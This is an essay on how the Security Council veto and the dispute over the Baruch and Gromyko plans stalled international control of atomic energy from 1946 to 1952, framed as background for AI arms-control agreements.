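# The Great-Power Veto and the Failure of Early Nuclear Arms Control, with Its Lessons for Agreements on Advanced AI

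## The Security Council veto and the setting of the 1946 atomic talks

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations created a commission to work out international control of atomic energy. The United States alone had the bomb. Over the next three years the American and Soviet governments failed to agree on a treaty, and much of their public quarrel was about the Security Council veto, which lets any of five states defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, wanted punishment for violators that no veto could stop. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban on the bomb first and would not give up the veto. Historians disagree about whether the veto caused the failure or was a symptom of a deeper problem. People who want states to agree on limits for advanced AI have returned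 to the case because they face some of the same powers and possibly some of the same obstacles.

### The voting rule

The UN Charter of June 1945 gave the Security Council the main responsibility for keeping the peace. In 1946 the Council had eleven members. China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) held permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elected the other six members. Article 27 allowed any seven members to decide a procedural matter. Other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member could defeat a resolution that the other ten supported. *Chapter V* of the United Nations Charter has required nine votes in a Council of fifteen since 1965, but the five permanent members keep their veto.

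Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had agreed on this formula at Yalta in February 1945. When smaller states questioned it at the San Francisco conference that spring, the American, British, Soviet and Chinese delegations defended it in a joint statement, which France also endorsed. The full text is in the United Nations' *Article 27*, a legal study of how the Council applied the rule up to 1954. The four delegations argued that the veto was not new, because every member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had been able to block a substantive decision. They added that the five permanent members would need the votes of at least two elected members to pass a resolution, and that five elected members voting together could also block one. Their main argument was that the permanent members would carry the primary responsibility for any enforcement, and that no such state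 would accept a duty to act on a decision it had opposed. The United States therefore made the veto a condition for the new organisation as much as the Soviet Union did.

The bargain put some limits on the veto. No single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, and a state that was party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council sought a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter. The duty to abstain did not apply under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military force, so a permanent member kept its vote even when the Council was considering measures against that member. The four delegations also applied the veto to the decision to open an investigation, arguing that an inquiry could start a chain of events ending in enforcement. A permanent member could therefore block an inquiry into an ally's conduct. When its own conduct was in question, it could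 deny that there was a "dispute", and the Council mostly avoided ruling on that point.

The four delegations had declared that when it was unclear whether a matter was procedural, deciding that question also required the agreement of all the permanent members, which made it subject to the veto. Several elected members later replied that the declaration was not part of the Charter and did not bind them. An early test came in the atomic talks on 10 July 1946, when the Council voted on whether Canada could join its discussion of the new commission's work. The Soviet delegate cast the only vote against and claimed that the matter was substantive. The Council's Mexican president treated it as procedural and invited the Canadian delegate to the table.

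Read literally, the requirement for "concurring votes" means that all five permanent members must vote in favour. In practice, the Council let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, beginning with a vote on Franco's Spain on 29 April 1946. It made sixty-four apparently substantive decisions this way between 1946 and 1954, according to the United Nations study, and all five permanent members affirmed the practice at one time or another. Abstention let a permanent member register dislike of a resolution without blocking it. A permanent member's negative vote had first defeated a substantive resolution ten weeks before the Spain vote, on 16 February, when the Council considered an American draft about the dispute of Syria and Lebanon with Britain and France.

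Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs" until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A veto can therefore stop the Council from acting, but it does not bar the victim of an armed attack or its allies from using force in self-defence. Under Articles 108 and 109, changes to the Charter need a two-thirds vote and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including every permanent member of the Council. No majority could therefore take the veto away from the Soviet Union or the United States without that state's consent. Governments could write a different voting rule into a separate treaty on atomic energy, but it would apply only to the states that chose to sign.

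### The monopoly and the Moscow agreement

The United States led in plants and materials as well as knowledge. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, listed a stockpile of bombs, the works at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supplies of ore, and a large group of people who had already done the work once. Britain and Canada shared some of the theory and access to raw materials. According to the report, it was generally accepted that this position would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

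The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the American authors wrote. It had help from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who gave Soviet agents the plans of the Nagasaki bomb, according to *United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out*, a history column from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. The Soviets already had part of the knowledge that the Americans were proposing to release step by step.

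The diplomacy began in Washington on 15 November 1945, when President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons, that no nation could keep a monopoly of them, and that the United Nations should take up their control. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, took the idea to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, and they surprised him by accepting the proposal with one change. The General Assembly could create a commission, but the commission had to report to the Security Council and answer to it "in matters affecting security".

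The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, treats the Soviet demand that the commission answer to the Security Council as far more than procedural. Most states in the Assembly leaned towards the United States, whereas in the Council the Soviet Union could veto whatever it disliked. Y-12's columnist goes further and calls the condition a way to assure Soviet control. This overstates the case, because a veto can only block action. The Council could instruct the commission only with seven votes and no objection from Washington, London or Paris, so the Americans could block instructions too. The Soviet demand also had some basis in the United Nations Charter, which both governments had signed six months earlier. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments.

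The General Assembly adopted the arrangement on 24 January 1946 as Resolution 1(I), its first resolution. It established the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with seats for Canada and every state on the Security Council. The Commission was to make proposals for exchanging basic scientific information, controlling atomic energy so as to confine it to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and setting up safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" to protect states that kept their word. The resolution directed the Commission to report to the Security Council, which could keep the reports secret in the interest of peace and would issue directions on security questions. *Atomic Energy Commission* (2009), a summary from the journal *International Organization*, records that the Council also had to approve the Commission's rules of procedure. The Commission could study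 and recommend, but its recommendations would not bind a government that had not agreed to them.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes needed an American position to bring to the Commission, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power corporation; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos during the war; and three industrial executives. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and, after about seven weeks, signed their report on 16 March 1946. The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion and expressly not as policy.

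The consultants concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors could not work, though they, like most people, had started with that idea. Plants that make fuel for power and plants that make explosive for bombs share much of the same process, so an inspector in a country with a lawful atomic industry has to judge what the operators intend. Barnard and colleagues thought that controls would have to cover every step from the mine to the weapon. They also thought that inspectors would need to know the work as well as the people they were watching, because an inspector cannot search intelligently for a factory built on a principle he has never heard of.

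They gave even more weight to the human problems of inspection. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Good engineers would not want such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Citizens would resent foreigners prying into industrial secrets, Americans probably as much as anyone. Each visit would also imply doubt about the host country's good faith, and that suspicion would itself tempt governments to start secret programmes as insurance.

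The consultants' remedy was to change what counted as a violation. An international control agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would take over every activity they classed as dangerous, and national governments would lose the legal right to carry out any of them. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning them into a weapon. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, work the mines and refineries, build and operate the separation plants and the large reactors, hold the stockpiles, and do all research on atomic explosives. If a government then opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation, whatever the ore was for. The consultants wanted this warning to come early enough for other states, "alone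 or in concert", to respond.

Much atomic work would stay under national control. Universities and firms could use radioactive tracers freely and run small research reactors under licence. They could eventually run power stations too, on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a determined state could undo the mixing, and reckoned that a government that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Denaturing was the first part of the scheme to draw questions. By 9 April, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had convened a group of the project's leading scientists to examine how much safety denaturing gave.

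The plan still included inspection. The Authority's geologists would need the right to enter any region and to return as knowledge improved. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant somewhere it had no right to go, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to admit inspectors. The consultants offered this court procedure only as an idea to explore.

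The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its property, since a UN guard at its plants could be little more than a token against the host country's army. Protection would come instead from a plan, probably written into the Authority's charter, to spread mines, reactors and stockpiles so as to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain little, because its rivals would have similar plants on theirs, and it would have publicly declared its hostile intent. The consultants acknowledged that other countries had no such protection under the existing distribution, with all the dangerous facilities inside the United States. Those countries could rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

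The report does not discuss punishment or the veto. The Department of Energy history says the omission of enforcement was intentional, to avoid terms that implied distrust of the Soviet Union. The plan's structure supplies another reason. If early warning and dispersed plants leave each state able to protect itself, safety does not depend on a vote to punish anyone. The consultants also thought it premature to settle questions of organisation before other governments had joined in. They suggested that some organ of the UN, "perhaps the Security Council itself", might oversee the Authority, but did not discuss what would happen if a permanent member used its veto there.

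### Four points at which one power can stop an agreement

The Authority would exist only once governments ratified its charter, so the earliest obstacle was refusal to join. A treaty's voting rules do not bind a state that stays outside it. After the First World War, the United States stayed out of the League of Nations because its Senate declined to ratify the treaty, even though its president had helped design the League. A permanent member could also veto the Commission's proposals in the Security Council, but this added little to its power, since a government that disliked the plan could refuse to sign.

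A state may accept a treaty in principle and still refuse inspection. For example, its government might turn back the Authority's geologists at the border when they ask to survey a mountain range. Without the survey, nobody can tell whether the country has an undeclared mine, so its compliance with the treaty cannot be verified.

The plan also had to take effect in stages, and a state could stop partway through. Barnard and colleagues put control of raw materials first and left the order of the remaining stages to negotiation. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The Soviet Union might therefore open its uranium deposits to the Authority in the early years, and Washington might then decide that conditions were not yet right for giving up its stockpile. A Soviet government that feared this would hesitate to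 take the first step.

In the consultants' plan, Article 27 applies most directly at the last stage, when a violation is known and the Council votes on punishment. If a permanent member seized the plutonium plant on its territory and the Authority reported the seizure, the other ten members of the Council could all vote for sanctions, and the violator's single vote would still defeat the resolution, because the duty to abstain does not cover Chapter VII. The other states could still act together outside the Council, but Article 51 would give them clear legal ground for using force only if the seizure amounted to an armed attack.

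## The proposals and the votes, 1946 to 1952

The UN Atomic Energy Commission first met on 14 June 1946 in New York, and Bernard Baruch opened by presenting the American plan. President Truman had appointed Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, that spring to turn the Acheson-Lilienthal Report into a negotiating position. Baruch kept the report's central idea of an international control agency that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. He added penalties for violators and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them.

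Gromyko replied on 19 June with a draft treaty. He restated its terms two years later, in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop producing and storing them. Within three months of the treaty's entry into force, they would destroy every weapon they had, finished or unfinished. A violation would count as a most serious crime against humanity, and each government would have six months to write severe penalties into its law.

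| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko draft, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The control agency owns or manages all dangerous activities and licenses the rest | Each state keeps its own mines and plants |
| Inspection | The agency's staff have a right of entry | None in the draft |
| Order of steps | Control first; the United States gives up its bombs once the system is working | Ban first; states destroy all bombs within three months |
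| Punishment | Swift international penalties for listed violations | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No veto on punishing atomic violations | No change to the Security Council veto |

Each side's plan required more of the other at the start. The Soviet draft required the United States to destroy its whole stockpile within three months and then rely on Soviet law to police Soviet laboratories. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs.

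### The Commission's vote of December 1946

The Commission spent the summer and autumn in committee. Its scientific advisers contributed little to its difficulties. The Colombian delegate later recalled in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) that they had declared unanimously that no technical reason prevented strict supervision.

On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 41 (I), on the reduction of armaments. It urged the Commission to finish its task quickly and asked the Council to speed up work on conventions that would create a system of control and inspection and ban atomic weapons. Gromyko relied heavily on this text. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he argued that it made a ban urgent and that the ban should therefore come first. The resolution supports his point about urgency, but the Assembly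 placed the ban in the same conventions as the control system and did not specify which should take effect first.

The Commission adopted its First Report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening. Kihss (1946) reported the same result in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The majority had based the report on the American proposals, including the end of the veto over punishment.

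Gromyko had opened the meeting with three objections, which the Australians summarised for their government. He said that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council's machinery, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that the first step should be a decision to prohibit atomic weapons.

In December 1946 the Soviet Union abstained when the Commission voted on its report. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that it vetoed the Baruch Plan in the Security Council that month. The Commission had twelve members, including Canada, and Article 27 gave none of them a veto there. The Soviet abstention could not stop ten other members from adopting the report, and it would not have counted as a veto in the Council either. The confusion is understandable, since the Herald Tribune predicted in its headline that Gromyko would oppose the report once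 it reached the Council. A veto did follow, almost eighteen months later.

### The Council sends the report back

Baruch resigned in the first week of January 1947, and the Council took up the report in February. Gromyko called the Commission's work useful for showing where each state stood, but he was much harder on the report. According to the UN Security Council record for 14 February, he said its main proposals grew out of a wish to secure one country's monopoly of atomic production, a monopoly that could not last anyway. He also complained that the Commission had lost eight months by making the ban wait for the rest of the American plan. He argued that states had outlawed poison gas and germ warfare by treaty and could do the same for the bomb while experts continued to work out the controls.

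Gromyko did not discuss a weakness in the analogy. The 1925 gas treaty banned only the use of gas, so states could still make and keep it. He also wanted to ban the production and possession of atomic weapons, and such a ban is far harder for outsiders to check.

Other delegations looked for something the whole Council could accept. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1947), Eduardo Zuleta Angel of Colombia said that all the members already agreed on three points: atomic energy should be used only for peaceful purposes, a binding multilateral convention should establish controls, and violators should face effective punishment. He quoted Gromyko in support of the third. On the veto, he thought a separate convention supplementing the Charter might make a formal amendment unnecessary, and he wanted the Commission to study the question. But he could not see how anyone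 could fairly ask the Americans to destroy their weapons before a control system existed.

Paul Hasluck of Australia also supported the report, though he thought some of the amendments the Soviet Union had just proposed might have merit. He advised the Council not to debate them in detail, because that would be worthwhile only if the Council meant to adopt the report as its own, and he saw no sign that it did. He said the Council should note the points of agreement and disagreement and let the Commission continue its work.

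The Council broadly took this course. On 10 March 1947 all eleven members voted for Resolution 20, urging the Commission to develop specific proposals and, in due course, to submit draft treaties. They also recorded that any agreement so far on parts of the report was preliminary, because no nation would finally accept any part until it had accepted the whole plan. The vote could be unanimous because nobody had to concede anything. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet delegate, made a related complaint two and a half years later in the UN Security Council's *446th and 447th Meetings* (1949). He said the Council had yielded to American pressure and avoided any decision on the Soviet amendments. It had not decided on the American plan either.

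### Two more reports

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union submitted its own proposals for international control, which for the first time included an inspection scheme. Most of the Commission found them inadequate and continued to work out the powers of an agency on the American model. The Commission adopted the results as its Second Report on 11 September 1947, by ten votes to one. The Soviet Union now voted against, and Poland abstained.

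On 17 May 1948 the Commission adopted its Third Report by nine votes to two. The report contained no draft treaty and recommended suspending the negotiations until either the Assembly found that the situation had changed or the Commission's permanent members (the five powers with a Security Council veto, and Canada) found a basis for agreement. In the UN Security Council debate of 22 June, General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, summarised the Commission's explanation that the deadlock arose mainly from conditions outside the Commission's competence.

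The Soviet Union and Ukraine cast the two votes against. Ukraine was a Soviet republic but had its own seat at the UN. It had replaced Poland on the Council, and therefore on the Commission, at the start of 1948.

### The veto of 22 June 1948

The United States submitted a draft resolution to the Council on 11 June 1948. By adopting it, the Council would accept all three reports and approve the main findings and proposals of the First and Second Reports as "the necessary basis" for an effective system of control. It would also approve the Third Report's recommendation to suspend the talks. The Secretary-General would then send the reports to the General Assembly with a record of the Council's approval.

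Philip Jessup, the American delegate, told the Council that there was no middle way between continuing an atomic arms race and agreeing on a system that all nations trusted. Tsarapkin later called this an ultimatum. Gromyko answered on 16 June that a state must decide the purpose of control before it controls anything, and that the only possible purpose was to enforce a ban. According to the UN Security Council record, he dismissed the Baruch Plan as a kind of international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they pleased.

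On 22 June, the day of the vote, Dmitry Manuilsky of Ukraine compared the American position on uranium to that of butchers who, when Chicago decided to stop the slaughter of cattle, replied that the city must first control the ore used to make their knives. His comparison left out a problem that had worried the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, which was that civil and military nuclear plants overlap and so are harder to tell apart than a slaughterhouse and a hardware shop.

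Nine members voted for the American draft: Argentina, Belgium, Canada, China, Colombia, France, Syria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. Faris el-Khouri of Syria, who was presiding, had announced before the vote that the matter was substantive, so the Soviet vote alone defeated the draft. Ukraine, which held an elected seat, had no veto.

McNaughton immediately proposed a shorter text, which he had evidently prepared for this result. It left out every word of approval and only directed the Secretary-General to send the three reports and the record of the Council's debates to the Assembly, "as a matter of special concern". He called it procedural, which would have meant that no permanent member could veto it.

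Gromyko objected that the Council would be referring an important question back to the Assembly, and that it had treated similar resolutions as substantive before. Jessup replied that the text was almost routine, because the reports were already public and any UN member could put them on the Assembly's provisional agenda whatever the Council did. El-Khouri sided with Canada and added that the elected members did not have to follow the great powers' San Francisco declaration.

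Gromyko could have invoked the declaration to try to veto the ruling that the matter was procedural, and then vetoed the resolution itself. He insisted that the declaration still stood, but said that he would not put the Council through the complicated procedure it had followed in earlier cases and had no wish to embarrass the President. He had little reason to press his case, since Jessup had just explained how the reports could reach the Assembly without the Council's help. The Council then passed the Canadian text as Resolution 52 by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. "I kept my word", Gromyko remarked. The classification did not affect the outcome, because with nine votes in favour and no permanent member against, the resolution would also have passed as a matter of substance.

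### What the veto did in law

The Soviet vote prevented the Council from approving the three reports, but they remained the Commission's published recommendations. The vote also left the Commission in existence. El-Khouri reasoned that because the American draft had contained the Council's approval for suspending the talks, its defeat meant that the Council had not authorised a suspension and the Commission was still formally in charge of the subject. This suited the Soviet delegation, which had argued against suspension. In practice the Commission did not resume work until the following year.

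A successful vote would have given the American plan the formal backing of the UN's main security body, which had some diplomatic value. It would not have created a control agency or obliged any state to give up a mine or a bomb. The draft would have instructed only the Secretary-General, who had to forward some documents. The Council would have approved the proposals as the basis for a system, but the system itself still needed a treaty, and no treaty text existed. Tsarapkin complained in the UN Security Council in 1949 that the Commission had come before the Council three times without a draft convention. The Colombian delegate, on the opposite side of the argument, had made much the same point on the day of the veto, saying that a control organ could come only from an agreement that all states had accepted.

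Approving a report as a sound basis for negotiation would not have bound states to the plan under Article 25 of the Charter. In that article, UN members promise to carry out the Council's decisions, but such approval does not direct a state to do anything. Article 26 also suggests that states had to consent, because the Council's plans for regulating armaments are "to be submitted to the Members", who can then accept them or not. To impose the plan as a binding order, the Council would have needed a very different resolution, which any permanent member could also have vetoed.

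If Gromyko had abstained on 22 June and the American draft had passed, the Commission would have suspended its meetings with the Council's approval. The Soviet Union could still have refused to join any treaty that followed, as it had made clear it would, and the United States would have needed its Senate's consent to ratify one.

### The Assembly's endorsement

A vote in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, came close to testing that supposition. On 4 November 1948 the Assembly adopted Resolution 191 (III) by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The resolution approved the main parts of the First and Second Reports in nearly the same words that the Soviet Union had vetoed in June, including the phrase about the necessary basis for an effective system. The American plan now had the support of a large majority of the world's governments. But the Assembly could only make recommendations,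 and the six votes against came from the Soviet Union and its allies.

Washington had hoped that the Assembly would also endorse suspending the talks, but many smaller states disliked the idea of giving up. The Assembly instead called on the Commission to resume its meetings and asked its permanent members to consult one another about a basis for agreement. Tsarapkin later presented this as a defeat for the Americans. The resolution supports him on that point, but the Assembly had also approved the plan itself, which he said less about.

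The UN Atomic Energy Commission met again in February 1949. On the 18th it adopted a resolution under which UN staff compiled its *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949). The same month the Soviet Union proposed that work begin at once on two conventions, one for the ban and one for control. By then it was asking for both to take effect together, a change from its 1946 position in the dispute over stages. The majority would not accept the proposal without agreement on what the control would consist of.

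In late July the Commission adopted an American resolution that further meetings would serve no useful purpose until the great powers had found common ground. It adopted a Chinese resolution at the same meeting and sent both to the Council. Canada then proposed, as it had the year before, that the Council pass the papers on. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British president of the Council, thought this procedure was so simple that it hardly needed speeches, but Manuilsky and Tsarapkin spoke at length. The Soviet Union offered a rival draft asking the Commission to continue its work. The French delegate supported the Canadian text, saying, according to the United Nations record, that it would let the Council discharge the only responsibility it had.

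The vote on 16 September 1949 repeated the pattern of Resolution 52. *Security Council resolution 74 (1949)*, the official voting record, lists nine members in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. The Council did not adopt the Soviet draft. Most of the delegates did not know that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb eighteen days before the vote. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

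### The end of the Commission

The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly on which both original proposals were based, but the arguments at the UN hardly changed. When the General Assembly returned to the subject that November, it considered two rival drafts. John Hickerson of the United States told the Assembly that he had listened for a new proposal from the Soviet delegate but heard only the old attacks on American motives. The Assembly voted by a large majority to ask the Commission's permanent members to continue their private consultations.

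Those consultations ended on 19 January 1950 over a separate dispute about who should represent China. The Communists had won the civil war there, but the Nationalist government still held the country's UN seat, and the Soviet delegate walked out when the other powers would not exclude the Nationalist representative. The Commission held no further meetings. In December 1950 the Assembly set up a committee to consider merging the Commission's work with that of the Commission for Conventional Armaments, a parallel body that was also deadlocked.

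On 11 January 1952 the Assembly dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission in Resolution 502 (VI), by 42 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions. The same resolution created a Disarmament Commission to deal with atomic and conventional weapons together. Like its predecessor, the new commission consisted of the Security Council's members and Canada, and worked under the Council.

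## The veto over punishing a violator

The Soviet veto of June 1948 stopped the Security Council from approving a set of reports. Baruch's clause concerned a different kind of vote, on what to do about a state that had signed the atomic treaty and then broken it, and the Council never had occasion to hold one.

### What Baruch asked for

In *The Baruch Plan*, his opening speech to the Commission, Baruch (1946) said the treaty should fix penalties for governments that committed any of five offences: illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb; illegally possessing or separating material fit for one; seizing a plant that the control agency owned or had licensed; wilfully interfering with the agency's work; and running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

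He wanted the penalties to be as "immediate and certain in their execution as possible", but he named none and left their severity to the governments that would sign. He suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the four victorious powers were then doing with the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

"There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch went on. He told the Commission that the veto concerned him only as it affected atomic energy, so the Soviet Union could have gone on vetoing resolutions about Spain or Iran. He did not specify what voting rule would replace unanimity. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a short history, says he demanded simple majority rule, but the speech contains no such demand.

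The American delegation filled part of this gap in a memorandum that summer. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a congressional committee, the Security Council would decide how to respond to the five offences, and the control agency would make administrative decisions by itself. Presumably any seven of the Council's eleven members could then have ordered punishment.

The Commission's majority recommended that the agency report a serious violation at once to the treaty's parties, the General Assembly and the Council. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, there would then be "no legal right by 'veto' or otherwise" to protect a wilful violator from the consequences. Mexico wanted to go further. The United Nations (1946) record of the first report includes a Mexican amendment under which no government could veto the agency's performance of its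 duties under the treaty. This would have protected the agency's daily work, such as sending out geologists or refusing a licence, whereas Baruch's clause applied after a serious violation.

### How the clause entered American policy

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants left punishment out of their report, but they expected a violation to lead to war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, warned them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. Wu retells a case that a member of the group sketched during the drafting. The ruler of an imaginary Ruritania sends soldiers to expel the agency's staff from a plant and puts his own scientists to work there. He needs about a year to make a bomb. The other countries get no satisfactory answer about their inspectors and go to war with him by conventional means. Their aircraft attack the plant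 first.

Baruch's team doubted that the other countries would act against a violator. Oppenheimer explained the report at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. Hancock (1946), one of Baruch's closest advisers, wrote in his note of the talk, *Memorandum of Conversation*, that Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would act quickly against a violator. Hancock recalled that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, but nobody had prepared. He doubted that official confirmation would have made the United States fight, and called this "the crux of the issue before us".

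Baruch wanted to write the punishment into the treaty. When his team met Acheson's committee and the consultants, every member of the Acheson-Lilienthal side opposed him. According to Wu, they apparently thought sanctions were unworkable in the politics of the time. Lilienthal conceded that their plan would only warn of a violation, and he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. The two groups also disagreed about how much warning the plan would give. The consultants estimated that a violator would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Baruch estimated three months to a year of warning, but Wu could not establish where he got that figure.

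Baruch pressed Byrnes, the Secretary of State, and eventually won Truman's approval for the penalties and the removal of the veto. Truman's memorandum to him appears to date from 7 June, a week before the speech, judging by its file number in the State Department's document collection *United States policy at the United Nations*. The service chiefs' replies follow it in the collection. Dwight Eisenhower for the Army and Chester Nimitz for the Navy doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces supported them. Wu found that their views played no part in the decision.

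Resistance continued after the speech. TIME reported that the speech ended to warm approval, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Inside the State Department, Doyle advised Acheson in late June (*Memorandum*, 1946) that the talks should keep to the control agency's functions and that it was unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now".

Truman had approved a sharp change of policy, since the United States had insisted on the veto only a year earlier. Wu offers several reasons for the change: awe at the bomb, growing mistrust of Moscow, and Baruch's disappointment when Byrnes refused to let him propose general disarmament. The last reason is a guess about Baruch's character. Wu also mentions frequent Soviet use of the veto, but this can explain little about the drafting, because TIME counted two Soviet vetoes in the Council's first five months, and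 Gromyko cast the second, over Franco's Spain, only after Baruch had spoken.

The Americans also risked little by giving up a veto in a Council where most members were their friends. But some of them wanted to keep the veto when their own bombs were at stake. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion on 22 August between Baruch's delegation and American officers. General George Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, should certify whether the conditions for giving up the bombs had been met. He thought this had "the merit of retaining the veto". Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's chief advisers, called it a very good suggestion, at least for some kinds of condition.

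### The American and Soviet cases

Baruch said that states had tried renouncing weapons without guarantees before, and that nobody would trust that method again. He said people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He also thought there would be no time for a long debate, because a government that seized one of the agency's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

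His other argument was that the Charter unfairly let a permanent member accused of building bombs vote on its own punishment. The Commission's majority reasoned that penalties would be useless if a state that had voluntarily signed the treaty could cancel them by its own vote. The Americans also pointed to the treaty's voluntary nature when they were accused of rewriting the Charter. Nobody would take the veto from the Soviet Union, they argued, because it and the United States would both agree not to use it for this one purpose. The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, praised the Americans for setting the example by offering to give up their own rights.

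Gromyko replied in July that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. He would accept no exception on any question of peace and security, including atomic weapons. His legal argument was weaker than his political one, because the permanent members could promise by treaty to abstain in certain cases without amending the Charter. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, agreed that the clause left the Charter's veto legally intact. But he thought it showed the Soviet government that Washington had decided to attack the basis of the postwar settlement, the principle that the great powers would act only together.

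Moscow had a further reason to refuse. The clause would have removed the American and Soviet vetoes alike, but only the Soviet Union had much to fear from it. In 1946 the Soviet Union could rely on two of the Council's eleven votes, its own and Poland's, and the other nine members could easily supply the seven needed for a decision against it. If the United States had broken the treaty, the Soviet Union would still have needed five more votes, most of them from governments friendly to Washington.

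The list of offences made this worse. Seizing a plant is easy to recognise, but "willful interference with the activities of the Authority" could cover many acts. A Soviet officer who turned the agency's geologists away from a naval base might be protecting a military secret or hiding a uranium mine. Seven members of the Council would decide which it was, and might treat his refusal as an international crime.

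### A permanent member caught building bombs

Acheson had a different objection to the clause. He did not mind taking the veto away from a violator, but he thought it would make no difference. Adviser John Ross, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded three hours of his views on 2 November 1946. Acheson called all the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said that the world had no marshal or sheriff to enforce the law automatically. He said that everyone in the United States had the Soviet Union in mind as the possible aggressor. If it broke the treaty, he expected the signatories to divide almost at once into two blocs, with Eastern Europe, India and probably China on the Soviet side, and Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America on the American side. The result would be war between two roughly equal camps, a danger that already existed without a treaty.

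Two prominent critics outside the State Department, Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, agreed that the clause was worthless, because punishing a great power meant war and the other signatories could act anyway. *Walter Lippmann, Strategic Internationalism, the Cold War, and Vietnam, 1943-1967* (Wasniewski, 2004) calls Lippmann the preeminent columnist of his era. Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce until September 1946, thought the order of the steps towards control mattered far more. He wrote that the veto question was "irrelevant and should never have been raised", according to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from Papers Past.

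To test their objection, suppose the treaty is in force and the agency runs large plants in several countries. Admiral Richmond Turner, one of the officers at the August meeting, expected the main plants to be in the permanent members' countries, since these were the chief industrial powers. The Soviet government sends troops into the plutonium plant on its territory, expels the foreign staff and starts to make bombs. The agency reports the seizure and nobody disputes the facts. Barnard (1948), one of the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, estimated in the lecture *Atomic Energy Control* that a violator would need at least a year to make enough bombs to matter in a war. Baruch estimated that the other states might have only three months.

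With the veto in place, the Soviet Union blocks sanctions that nine members of the Council vote for. The United States, Britain and France can still stop trading with the Soviet Union immediately, and they can mobilise. Article 51 would not clearly cover bombing the plant, because Soviet troops have not attacked another country. Governments that expect to face Soviet atomic bombs within a year might bomb it anyway.

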